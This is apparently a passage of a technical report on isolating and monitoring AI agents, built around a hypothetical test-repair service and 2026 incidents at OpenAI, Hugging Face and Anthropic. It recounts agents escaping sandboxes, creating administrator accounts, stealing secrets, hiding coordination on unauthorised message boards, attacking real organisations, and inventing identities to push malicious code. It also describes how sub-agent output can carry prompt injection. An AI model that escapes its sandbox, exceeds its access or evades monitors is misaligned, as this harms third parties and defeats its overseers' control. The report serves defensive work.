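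Operators don't have to write this program themselves. Kyverno, a policy engine that can check signatures, is widely used, according to *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026) from CNCF, the foundation that hosts both Kyverno and Kubernetes. The test-repair service uses a single base image, so its rule could list that image's digest. Checking signatures becomes worthwhile when the build system produces new images every day, because it removes the need to update the list.

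Kubernetes can also check each image with an outside service, but this feature is off by default. The sample configuration in its documentation accepts images if that service fails. A sandbox operator should reverse this setting, even though new jobs will then wait during an outage. The documentation also suggests that users could mark a pod to request an emergency override of the policy, but Kubernetes doesn't verify the mark. Someone with a stolen credential could add it, so the outside service needs to confirm the emergency through another source.

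### What admission control can't stop

Admission controllers apply to requests that create, change or delete something, but they can't block requests to read. When agents at Hugging Face used stolen access to read the cluster's secrets, only narrower permissions could have stopped them. Admission control also doesn't apply to a program that an intruder starts on a machine without going through the API server.

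An intruder with enough permissions can remove the rules that would block an attack. SUSE's *Threat Model*, written for an admission controller, covers an attacker who deletes the controller's registration in the cluster. It recommends strictly limiting who has permission to do this. It lists no mitigation for an attacker who has a cluster administrator's credential.

Both limits matter for judging Hugging Face's repairs. The company says it deployed "additional guardrails and stricter admission controls", but its disclosure doesn't list the new rules. On 12 July, agents had created a privileged pod in one of its sandbox clusters with access to the host's network, processes and files. The Baseline level forbids all of these, so enforcing it would have blocked the request as the agents made it. However, if their credential gave full administrator rights on that cluster, they could have changed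 the namespace's label and tried again. They would still have needed that extra step, which would have left a conspicuous change in the log.

The orchestrator's credential should therefore not allow it to edit namespace labels. The same risk is an argument against giving each run its own namespace, because the orchestrator would need permission to create namespaces and, unless another rule fixed their labels, could choose their security level. Separate namespaces do make cleanup easier, since deleting a namespace removes everything in it and blocks new objects while the deletion is in progress.

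### Caps on jobs and retries

A legitimate request can do damage if someone repeats it thousands of times. Kubernetes can cap the number of pods in a namespace or the memory those pods can request. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* explains that Kubernetes rejects any request that would put a namespace over its limit. These caps work even if an intruder has the orchestrator's credential, as long as the credential doesn't grant permission to change them.

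The test-repair service could use these limits on ten machines with 256 GB of memory each:

| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on one machine | 60 | 60 jobs at 4 GB need 240 GB, which leaves 16 GB for the host |
| Pods in the sandbox namespace | 600 | This is the capacity of all ten machines |
| Jobs for one customer | 20 | One customer can't fill the service |
| Jobs for one project | 5 | Copies of the same agent may start their tests together |
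| Attempts at one job | 3 | One job can use at most 90 minutes of sandbox time |
| Retries across the service | 10% of new jobs | A shared failure can't multiply the load |

The last limit matters when a shared service breaks. If the package mirror fails and 1,000 jobs fail with it, retrying each job twice would add 2,000 starts while the mirror is recovering. With the 10% limit, the orchestrator retries only 100 jobs and asks customers to resubmit the other 900. It should also wait a few minutes before each retry, and vary the wait randomly so that the jobs don't all restart at once.

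Retries also help attackers. Suppose an attempt to escape the sandbox works 1% of the time and otherwise crashes the machine. Three attempts have about a 3% chance of success, and 100 attempts have about a 63% chance. The orchestrator should retry a job only after a platform failure, and a person should look at any job whose machine crashes twice. Kubernetes normally restarts a container that exits, which could give the code extra attempts that the orchestrator doesn't count, so the operator has to turn this off for sandboxes.

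### Separate machines and clusters

By default, the Kubernetes scheduler may put a sandbox on any machine with enough room, including one that also runs the credential service. Operators can prevent this by reserving a pool of machines for sandboxes, which requires two settings. A taint on each machine in the pool keeps other work off it by turning away pods that don't explicitly tolerate the taint. A node selector on each sandbox pod restricts it to machines with the pool's label.

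The cluster has to enforce these settings, since an intruder who can create pods could leave the selector out. Kubernetes has admission controllers that tie a namespace to particular machines, but they are off by default and still in early development. A custom admission rule can do the same.

A compromised machine might also relabel itself as trusted to attract pods that carry secrets. The NodeRestriction admission controller lets a kubelet change only its own machine's record and the pods assigned to that machine. It also stops the kubelet from removing taints or altering the labels reserved for isolation. Kubernetes 1.36 doesn't enable it by default, so operators should check that their cluster uses it.

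Separate machines don't contain an intruder who can become administrator of the whole cluster. On 19 July, agents escaped the package mirror's container through a publicly known kernel flaw and took over the host machine. They then moved through the connected environment and gained control of the cluster. Running untrusted code in a separate cluster would add another boundary, but only if the clusters don't share credentials. At Hugging Face, an agent used one stolen connector credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations.

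The test-repair service could sensibly use three clusters, each with its own administrators: one for sandboxes, one for the mirror and proxy, and one for the orchestrator and credential service. The orchestrator can then create pods in the sandbox cluster, but an administrator of the sandbox cluster has no rights over the orchestrator. This arrangement duplicates work and leaves capacity idle, because each cluster needs its own upgrades and spare machines. A small operator might reasonably combine the first two clusters, but shouldn't run untrusted code in the cluster that manages everything else.

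### Where the agent loop should run

The agent loop can run outside the sandbox or inside it, next to the code it starts. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's loop inside the virtual machine, then moved it out for reliability. Anthropic notes that the original design had a security advantage because nothing outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception, whereas Claude Code has an outside process that can.

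In return, Claude can now help the user find the fault when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic considers the security cost minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections any code the agent runs can use. This is a good argument about the code, but the loop can also use tools that run elsewhere. Anthropic separately moved local tool servers, which connect the model to programs such as databases, out of the virtual machine. A misled loop could misuse one of these servers without running any code in the sandbox. Anthropic treats the servers like other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

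The case for running the loop outside the sandbox is stronger for a hosted service. When Anthropic kept everything in one container for its Managed Agents service, engineers couldn't tell a bug in the harness from a lost connection or a dead container. To investigate, they would have had to open a shell in a container that often held customers' data. The harness now writes each event to a log outside both itself and the sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that the log is enough to reconstruct the whole run.

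The change also made the service faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may not need. The median wait for the model's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

If the harness crashes after a command has run but before it records the result, a new harness recovering from the log may run the command again. Rerunning a test is harmless, but pushing a change twice may not be, which is another reason to have a separate program do the push.

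The loop's privileges seem to matter more than its location. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants they examined enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. If hostile input takes over such a program, the attacker also controls the file-access check. The test-repair service should therefore run the loop outside the sandbox but give it almost no authority. Each run gets its own harness process, which can send commands to one sandbox and queries to one model. It can request that the orchestrator replace a failed sandbox or end the run, but it can't choose an image, change a network rule or run a command on the host. An attacker who took over the harness would get control of an already untrusted sandbox and a model token with a spending limit.

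### Trust between agents

An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent with its own instructions and context. This can improve security. Suppose the test-repair agent needs to know whether a new release of a package renamed a function. A sub-agent with no tools can read the release notes and return only the old and new names. If the notes contain malicious instructions, the main agent never reads them.

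The protection fails if the sub-agent returns free text and the main agent trusts it because it came from inside the system. Poisoned release notes could lead the sub-agent to report that the tests pass only with a security check turned off. The main agent might have been suspicious of that claim on a web page, but it now looks like the sub-agent's own finding. Anthropic warns that trusting sub-agents' output more than raw tool results creates a new route for prompt injection.

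A safer rule is to trust a sub-agent's answer no more than the least trusted material it has read. The harness can enforce part of this by accepting only fixed fields, such as a function name of up to 100 characters. Where the main agent needs free text, the harness should mark it as untrusted and scan it as it would a web page. Anthropic uses a similar check in Claude Code and Cowork, where proxies can inspect a tool's output before the model reads it. A small, fast model is enough for this inspection. Fixed fields are more dependable than scanning, although a false answer can still fit the format.

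The orchestrator should give each sub-agent no more access than its parent has and count it towards the parent's limits. If every agent could start two more, a single agent would have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation alone. Agents in Anthropic's hosted service can pass sandboxes to one another. The new agent inherits any files or background programs that the previous one left, so agents with different levels of trust should not share a sandbox.

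Messages between agents also need a verified sender. In part of its training, OpenAI lets agents delegate work and gives them an official tool for communicating with each other. It thinks the unauthorised message boards grew partly out of habits learned with that tool. OpenAI is now training models to resist manipulation through unverified channels, though it doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself.

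Training can reduce that risk, but the orchestrator can also control the official channel directly. It can attach the sender's run number to each message, deliver messages only within one job, and reject an assignment from any agent that isn't the recipient's parent. An agent on the message board in July, by contrast, could hand out hundreds of assignments without permission from OpenAI's orchestrator.

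## Detecting an intrusion, stopping it and rebuilding

An orchestrator can reject an unauthorised assignment only if the agent sends it through the official channel. The agents at OpenAI used their own message boards, so the orchestrator never received their assignments. An operator also needs records that reveal such activity, and a plan for stopping it.

### Records kept outside the sandbox

Code that becomes administrator in a sandbox can edit any log there, and the orchestrator deletes whatever is left at the end of the run. The operator should therefore collect records from the components around the sandbox. The test-repair service needs four kinds:

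| Record | Source | Contents | An event that should raise an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Egress proxy and cluster firewall | Run, destination, decision, amount of data | The proxy tries to reach anything except the mirror |
| Identity | Credential service and the services that accept its tokens | Every token issued and every use of it | Someone uses a token that the service never issued |
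| Control plane | Kubernetes API server and orchestrator | Every change to a pod, role or label, and who made it | A new administrator account or a privileged pod |
| Host | Sensor on the host, outside the microVMs | Programs started, rights gained, crashes | A program starts that isn't part of the host's image |

Each kind of record has gaps that another can fill. For example, a forged token doesn't appear in the credential service's log, but the mirror's log shows its use. If an intruder starts a program directly on a host, the API server has no record of it, but the host's sensor can report it. Network records can also show what an intruder didn't take. Agents logged in to one of Hugging Face's internal databases, and the company used its network logs to rule out bulk copying, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

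All four kinds belong in an add-only store like the one for the credential service's log. The monitored systems shouldn't hold the monitoring tools' credentials. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report any interference with the sensors, but an intruder with such credentials might be able to disable them or send false data.

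The records also have to be kept long after the runs end. OpenAI traced the agents' first file in the mirror to 20 April, 91 days before it responded on 20 July. If records were deleted after 90 days, the entry for that file would already have been lost.

### What a virtual machine hides

The virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also keeps out the endpoint detection software that companies use to watch programs on their computers for signs of an attack. From the host, all of Cowork's activity looks like a single opaque process, as Anthropic had to explain to companies' security teams.

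Anthropic acknowledges that exporting event logs afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring. Exported logs can help explain an intrusion later, but they arrive too late to help stop one that takes minutes.

The same problem affects the microVMs in the test-repair service. The harness runs outside them, so it can record every command the agent issues and every reply as it happens, but not what a test or an installed package does after the command starts. A sensor inside the guest could record this activity, but code that gained administrator rights could switch it off, so the host should raise an alert if the sensor stops reporting. gVisor has an advantage because the Sentry receives every system call from the sandbox and can record it.

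Even a complete log may not reveal misuse of an approved connection. Anthropic points out that if malicious instructions in a document lead an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An investigator may never notice such a leak, so the allowlist and the limits on each token have to prevent it.

### OpenAI's three responses

On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to find services that respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

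That decision left everything in place, including the two administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have prevented agents from running commands through their extensions to the mirror, which they first did on 29 June. A test of hacking skills is bound to set off security alerts, which may be why the staff didn't treat this one as an emergency. A better criterion would have been whether the activity stayed within the task's assigned target, which didn't include the mirror.

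The response of 5–6 July was much stronger. OpenAI preserved the old mirror's storage and had a rebuilt mirror running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuild removed the unauthorised accounts and extensions but left in place a cache that every run could write to, flaws that nobody had yet reported, and models that had learned to use the mirror for messages.

The June responders had identified the message board, but the leaders of the July response didn't know about it. A shared incident file containing the June findings might have led them to ask whether agents could build another board.

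The alert on 19 July concerned unusual identity-related requests involving the mirror's roles. OpenAI's chronology shows how much happened before responders began stopping the runs:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents gain administrator control of a host | 3 hours 56 minutes |
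| 16:48 | An agent creates a mirror administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete that account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI took three steps that each removed something visible:

| Step | What it ended | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ended six pods | Programs that agents had started in the cluster | The agents' cluster rights and any tokens they had copied |
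| Disabled 311 repositories | Known message channels | The stored files and any other shared space that runs could write to |
| Removed 22 administrator accounts | Logins that agents had created | The stolen signing key, which could produce new administrator tokens |

OpenAI then blocked the known routes to administrator rights. It initially denied all outbound traffic from research workloads and later removed the mirror from that environment, so the stolen key no longer gave access to anything there. It reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, its database and its storage.

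Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work with the research model's family had stopped, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. An operator can find every copy quickly only with an up-to-date list of which model each job uses.

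### How Hugging Face found and analysed the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its disclosure of 16 July says that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. But according to noze, the company's later technical report found that several tools produced signals during the attack and nobody raised their priority or combined them in time.

Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Agents first obtained secrets from a production worker early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

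The test-repair service could correlate signals by run number. A refused connection from run 4821 probably comes from a badly configured test. If a host sensor also reports a crash and someone uses the run's package token from an unfamiliar address, the system should page a person, even though none of the three events would justify a page on its own.

According to the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face compared the logs it had recovered from the agents' outside base with its own records from the dataset workers and the platform. The comparison mattered because an attacker's log isn't reliable evidence. SANS, which trains security professionals, warns that the agents partly invented the evidence they left behind. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoys.

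The company used language models to analyse the recorded actions and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, and ran it on its own machines. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

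Hugging Face and SANS both advise defenders to prepare such a model before they need it. SANS adds that a procedure for requesting an exception from a commercial provider does not replace a tested model. The model needs its own sandbox because it reads text that an attacker wrote. After its phishing exercise, Anthropic similarly noted that investigation tools are open to attack. A forensic model with a read-only copy of the evidence and no network access could still write a misleading report, but it couldn't send the evidence anywhere.

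### The order of containment

The failures at the two companies suggest this order for the test-repair service:

1. Stop new jobs. A new run can pick up whatever earlier runs left in shared storage, as agents did when they discovered the message board. The orchestrator refuses submissions and retries, and the hosts pause running sandboxes without deleting them.
2. Cut egress from the whole cluster at once. Copying evidence can take hours, and a compromised service could keep sending data out in the meantime. Closing one route at a time also gives an intruder the chance to switch to another, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes at Hugging Face.
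3. Preserve evidence. Responders save the memory and disks of the paused sandboxes, the mirror's storage and the logs before the later steps change them. The Hugging Face credentials that helped to link the two companies' investigations were among files that OpenAI had preserved.
4. Revoke tokens and replace signing keys. Cutting the operator's egress doesn't stop an intruder from using a copied token on another network, and a stolen signing key can produce more. No compromised machine should receive a new secret, or the intruder may steal that one too.
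5. Clear shared writable storage. If this came before revocation, someone with a valid token could fill the storage again. If it came after the rebuild, new machines might load an altered image or a stolen key from it.
6. Rebuild hosts and the control plane from known-good images. Cleaning a machine works only if responders find every change, while a fresh installation doesn't depend on that. The images need current patches, and their approved digests must come from outside the affected systems.
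7. Test. A new sandbox should fail to reach the internet, another run's files and the management interfaces, and every old token should fail. Checking only the known flaw isn't enough, because agents got out through OpenAI's rebuilt mirror by another route.
8. Resume gradually, starting with the jobs that carry the least risk. In early July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests the day after the rebuilt mirror came online. After 20 July, it reviewed each type of workload separately and didn't automatically clear even the lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

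Step 4 should cover every secret that a compromised machine could read, including those that don't appear in the logs. At Hugging Face, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the company found after decrypting the agents' data.

Responders may need to revoke some credentials before they finish preserving evidence. If they find a working key to a customer's repository, they should revoke it immediately and tell the customer, because the intruder may be using it from outside the cluster. Revoking a key destroys little evidence as long as the credential service keeps its record of it, whereas nobody can examine a disk after it is deleted.

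Cutting all egress and pausing the jobs gives investigators time without leaving the intruder free to continue. Some security teams prefer to watch an intruder quietly before cutting access, so that they can find every foothold and remove them together. This has some merit, since a partial clean-up warns the intruder, but the case for it is much weaker against agents that can go from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours.

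Deleting the sandbox alone is faster and disrupts only one customer, but it removes much less:

| What the intruder has | After deletion alone | After the full order |
|---|---|---|
| A program in the sandbox | Gone | Gone, with a copy kept as evidence |
| A copied package token | Works until it expires | Revoked |
| A stolen signing key | Can still create tokens | The services reject its tokens |
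| A file in shared storage | Available to the next run | Deleted |
| Control of the host | Still in place | Removed by the rebuild |
| Source code already sent outside | Still in the intruder's hands | Still in the intruder's hands |

The last row of the table shows why responders have to find out what left the network and whom to notify. Hugging Face, for example, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

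The full order would stop every customer's jobs for hours and perhaps days, so the service shouldn't start it for each refused connection. For a single unexplained alert, it could pause one run and leave that run's sandbox intact for inspection. It should start the full order immediately if it finds a new administrator account, a privileged pod or a token that nobody issued, because any of these means an intruder may already control something outside the sandbox.

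### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI has expanded its use of automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

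The most useful part of this rule is that uncertainty leads to a pause. On 27 June, the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have cleared the alert, and the run would have had to stop. On 19 July, if notification and review had each taken 30 minutes, the run would have paused by 13:03, before agents read the secrets at 14:43. However, both of those alerts came from security tools, while OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with the monitors that read reasoning. An operator should apply the same deadline to alerts from both sources.

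OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the agents had done. The 27 June decision also shows that an early alert is of little use if the people who receive it let the run continue.

An outside review in October 2026 found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports. In its earlier report on the July incident, OpenAI said it had extended its monitors to the reinforcement-learning training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aimed to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a week after the review, describes four layers of automated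 monitoring followed by a human response.

A pause also has to cover the right jobs. About 1,200 agents used the main message board in July, so stopping one run would have left the rest working from the same notes. After the incident, OpenAI began developing tools to stop evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task. In November it announced Control Room, described on its *Safety* news page as a new way to track and stop AI workloads.

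For this to work, the orchestrator has to label each job before it starts, and the code in the sandbox must not be able to change the labels. The test-repair service could record the customer, project, model version, base-image digest and approved package list for every run. If one run installed a poisoned date-handling package, a responder could then pause every other run that used the same version and let unrelated repairs continue. If the intruder had reached the mirror or the orchestrator, the labels could no longer be trusted, and the responder would have to stop everything.

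## Testing the isolation, and the dispute over whether it is enough

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the July 2026 intrusion, Anthropic checked whether its own models had escaped their test environments. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

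Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the environment, which belonged to an evaluation company called Irregular, had a live connection, so Claude did not have to escape from anything to get online. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about the connection, and Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between them.

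In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the attacks.

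Six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, broke into something. That rate doesn't measure how often the isolation failed, because an agent that solved its exercise without going online would have left no sign that the connection was open. The count was also incomplete. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

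Trying to open an outside website from each environment would probably have exposed the fault before the evaluation began. Instead, both companies relied on a description of the environment that nobody had checked. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". Neither sentence blocks a connection, but the instruction still makes sense if the firewall fails, while the description becomes false and may mislead the model.

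### Checks that should fail

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. The test-repair service could do this with a probe, a small program that runs in an ordinary sandbox and attempts things that should be impossible:

| The probe tries to | Correct result | What a different result would mean |
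|---|---|---|
| Contact a test server that the operator runs on the public internet | No connection, either directly or through the proxy | Code can send data out |
| Look up a name in a domain that the operator owns | No answer, and no query reaches the domain's server | Name lookups are a way out |
| Contact a second test sandbox | No connection | Runs can reach each other |
| Contact the API server, the kubelet, the credential service and the metadata address | No connection | The control plane is exposed |
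| Read marked files in a host home directory and another run's workspace | The files don't exist | Someone has mounted the wrong folder |
| Leave a file in the package mirror for a second run | The mirror refuses it | Runs can exchange messages |
| Reuse a package token more than 10 minutes after its run ended | The mirror rejects it | Tokens outlive their runs |

A sandbox with a broken network would pass most of these checks, so the probe should also confirm that it can download an approved package. The operator should run the probe on an ordinary machine too, to confirm that it can reach the test server when nothing blocks it. The test server needs its own log, because data can leave the sandbox even if the reply never arrives and the probe reports an error.

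The probe should run on each host before its first job, after any change to an image, a firewall rule or the mirror, and once a night in case someone has changed a setting by hand. If a check gives the wrong result, the orchestrator should stop sending jobs to that host. In a separate test cluster, the operator can switch off the proxy's rules to see whether the cluster firewall blocks the traffic without them.

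A guide from AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, pairs questions about a sandbox with the evidence that would answer them. For example, it pairs resource limits with exhaustion tests, and the question of what survives a run with evidence of deletion. In the test-repair job, an exhaustion test would try to start 513 processes and confirm that the last one fails while a neighbouring sandbox keeps working normally.

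Scripted checks find only the faults their writers anticipated. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model must stop and report if it succeeds, and people must supervise it closely. The test should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI also plans continuous automated testing of its isolation. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have built a benchmark that measures how well models can escape from sandboxes, but a model's score can't show that a particular operator's sandbox is safe.

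Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard* describes how the company, which sells secure software packages, regularly audits its own sandbox and has AI agents try to break the code. The company turns every finding into a test that fails until engineers fix the fault, and fails again if a later change brings it back.

Evaluators should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when it doesn't. The test-repair service could run each project's tests once before the agent starts, to check that the mirror has every package they need.

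The most common faults may be ordinary configuration mistakes. Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The monitors found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox software.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a working key but gives access to nothing. The operator leaves it where an intruder would search and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the decoy, so false alarms should be rare. That reliability matters in a test of hacking skills, where responders may dismiss other alerts as part of the exercise.

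In the test-repair service, each host, the package mirror and the cluster's secret store could hold a different decoy key, so that an alarm also shows where the intruder found the key. The sandbox should hold none, because a badly written test that tries every key it finds could set off a false alarm.

Decoys don't stop an intruder, and they raise no alarm if the intruder copies a key without using it or tries it on a service that the operator can't monitor. A decoy among the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July would have helped only once an agent tried it. The operator should use each decoy occasionally to check that the alarm reaches a person.

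### The arithmetic of layers

Anthropic admits that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The benefit of adding layers depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose an agent has to get past three layers, each of which fails in 5% of attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in one attempt is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one complete failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000125)^1000, or about 12%.

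Suppose that in 1% of attempts something defeats all the layers at once, such as a stolen credential that controls them all. The chance of complete failure rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01% per attempt, roughly eighty times higher.

| Illustrative design | Complete failure per attempt | At least one in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.0125% | 12% |
| Four independent layers | 0.0006% | 0.6% |
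| Three layers and a 1% shared cause | 1.01% | Over 99.9% |
| Four layers and a 1% shared cause | 1.00% | Over 99.9% |

If the same cause can make every layer fail, a fourth layer adds almost no protection. The operator would do better to give each layer its own credential and administrators.

Real attempts aren't independent either. If a machine's firewall is set wrongly, every run on it can escape the same way until someone corrects the setting. In July, agents also told one another what worked. Both effects make the 12% figure hard to apply to a real system, even one without a shared credential.

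The operator can use the same arithmetic to estimate how much testing a layer needs. A layer that fails 5% of the time has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 60 independent attempts in a row, so 60 clean results are fair evidence that its failure rate is below 5%. To show that the whole stack fails in fewer than 0.0125% of attempts, the operator would need about 24,000 clean results. It is more practical to test each layer with the others switched off, then look for credentials, settings files and people that several layers depend on. These estimates cover random failures, not a capable attacker who searches for an attempt that works.

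### Can good engineering contain agents?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes up the dispute over whether these measures are enough. He says he is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments.

Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quotes, believes that a 2025 model with public weights, given a suitable harness, could make this kind of escape and break into most networks. He thinks the July intrusion is surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that cybersecurity fundamentals three decades old still decide the outcome. He was writing for Sophos, which sells security products.

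Anthropic's incidents fit this view well. The connection was already open, and Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended. OpenAI's failures were partly of the same kind. Green criticises the company for rebuilding its package mirror without patching a known flaw in the machine's kernel.

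Ptacek's claim about older models is a guess, though, and better maintenance alone would not have stopped the July escape, because it used a flaw nobody had reported. The engineering case for removing connections is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping a connected service patched.

The argument that isolation is not enough starts with what the models can do, including their escapes from virtual machines in tests this year. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says flatly that a virtual machine won't contain an agent. But Trail of Bits, the security company he quotes, was writing about an "off-the-shelf VM", in which even a display adds code that can be attacked, so its conclusion doesn't rule out a stripped-down design such as Firecracker.

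The need for useful access is a harder problem, because an agent can misuse a connection it is allowed to make, as in the Cowork case. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of a gym's agent that could call only the approved booking service but could act on anyone's reservation.

An agent can misuse internet access that it was deliberately given. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, as Schneier reports in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. The models ran without their usual safeguards on a hacking task, so the rate of 10 in 122 is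 weak evidence about ordinary work. Still, no test of the network boundary would have found a fault, because the agents were supposed to have internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages, and in another case it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

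Green extends the problem to agents that belong to different people. He argues that if personal agents act on one another's email and shared documents as OpenAI's agents acted on their message boards, a worm could spread through messages that take over each agent and make it pass them on. He knows of no self-spreading attack of this kind outside tests, but one would not require breaking out of a sandbox.

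An operator could prevent much of this by giving agents less access, but that would make them less useful. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That level of access is now routine, and the company thinks that not deploying agents also means giving up more than it used to. The test-repair job mostly avoids this conflict because it needs only one package mirror, while an assistant that answers email needs more access than that.

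Human error affects even simple designs. Anthropic and Irregular both misunderstood the same environment, and the first review of the damage missed an incident. Green says an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the message board in late May and did nothing. Automated probes can help people find such mistakes sooner, but people still write the probes and decide how to respond to alarms.

If the isolation fails, the model's behaviour may be the last protection. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real and the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing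 the task and its actions were reckless.

In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Training has apparently helped, but a 30% failure rate is far too high for it to replace a firewall.

### Why buyers can't compare sandboxes

Most companies will buy a sandbox instead of building one. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem is that nobody can tell a good sandbox from a bad one. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* criticizes the current use of "sandbox" for anything from a container with a system-call filter to a policy file stored beside the agent it is supposed to restrict.

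NanoVMs' *The Shell is Not a Sandbox* (2026) accuses sandbox providers of knowing nothing about security and says that running a program in Firecracker is no safer than running it on a rented Amazon server. The comparison is fair about what the program can reach, since neither arrangement limits network access or protects credentials unless someone adds the rules. But it overlooks the benefit of giving each job a separate machine.

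These critics often have something to sell. NanoVMs offers a competing way to isolate programs, and Whiteley has been chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments. But their complaint seems justified. Willison, who has tried many of these products, says they rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He said this in May, before he helped release his own sandbox software in November. Even the specialists who compared 14 products for Pillar got Claude Code's file limits wrong.

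*The Sandboxing Manifesto* proposes treating a sandbox as a claim that a test could prove wrong. "Secure isolation" is too vague to test, but a seller could publish the claim "Code in this sandbox can connect only to the package mirror" with the probe that checks it and the date of the last result. A buyer could then run the same probe on two products before giving either one private code.
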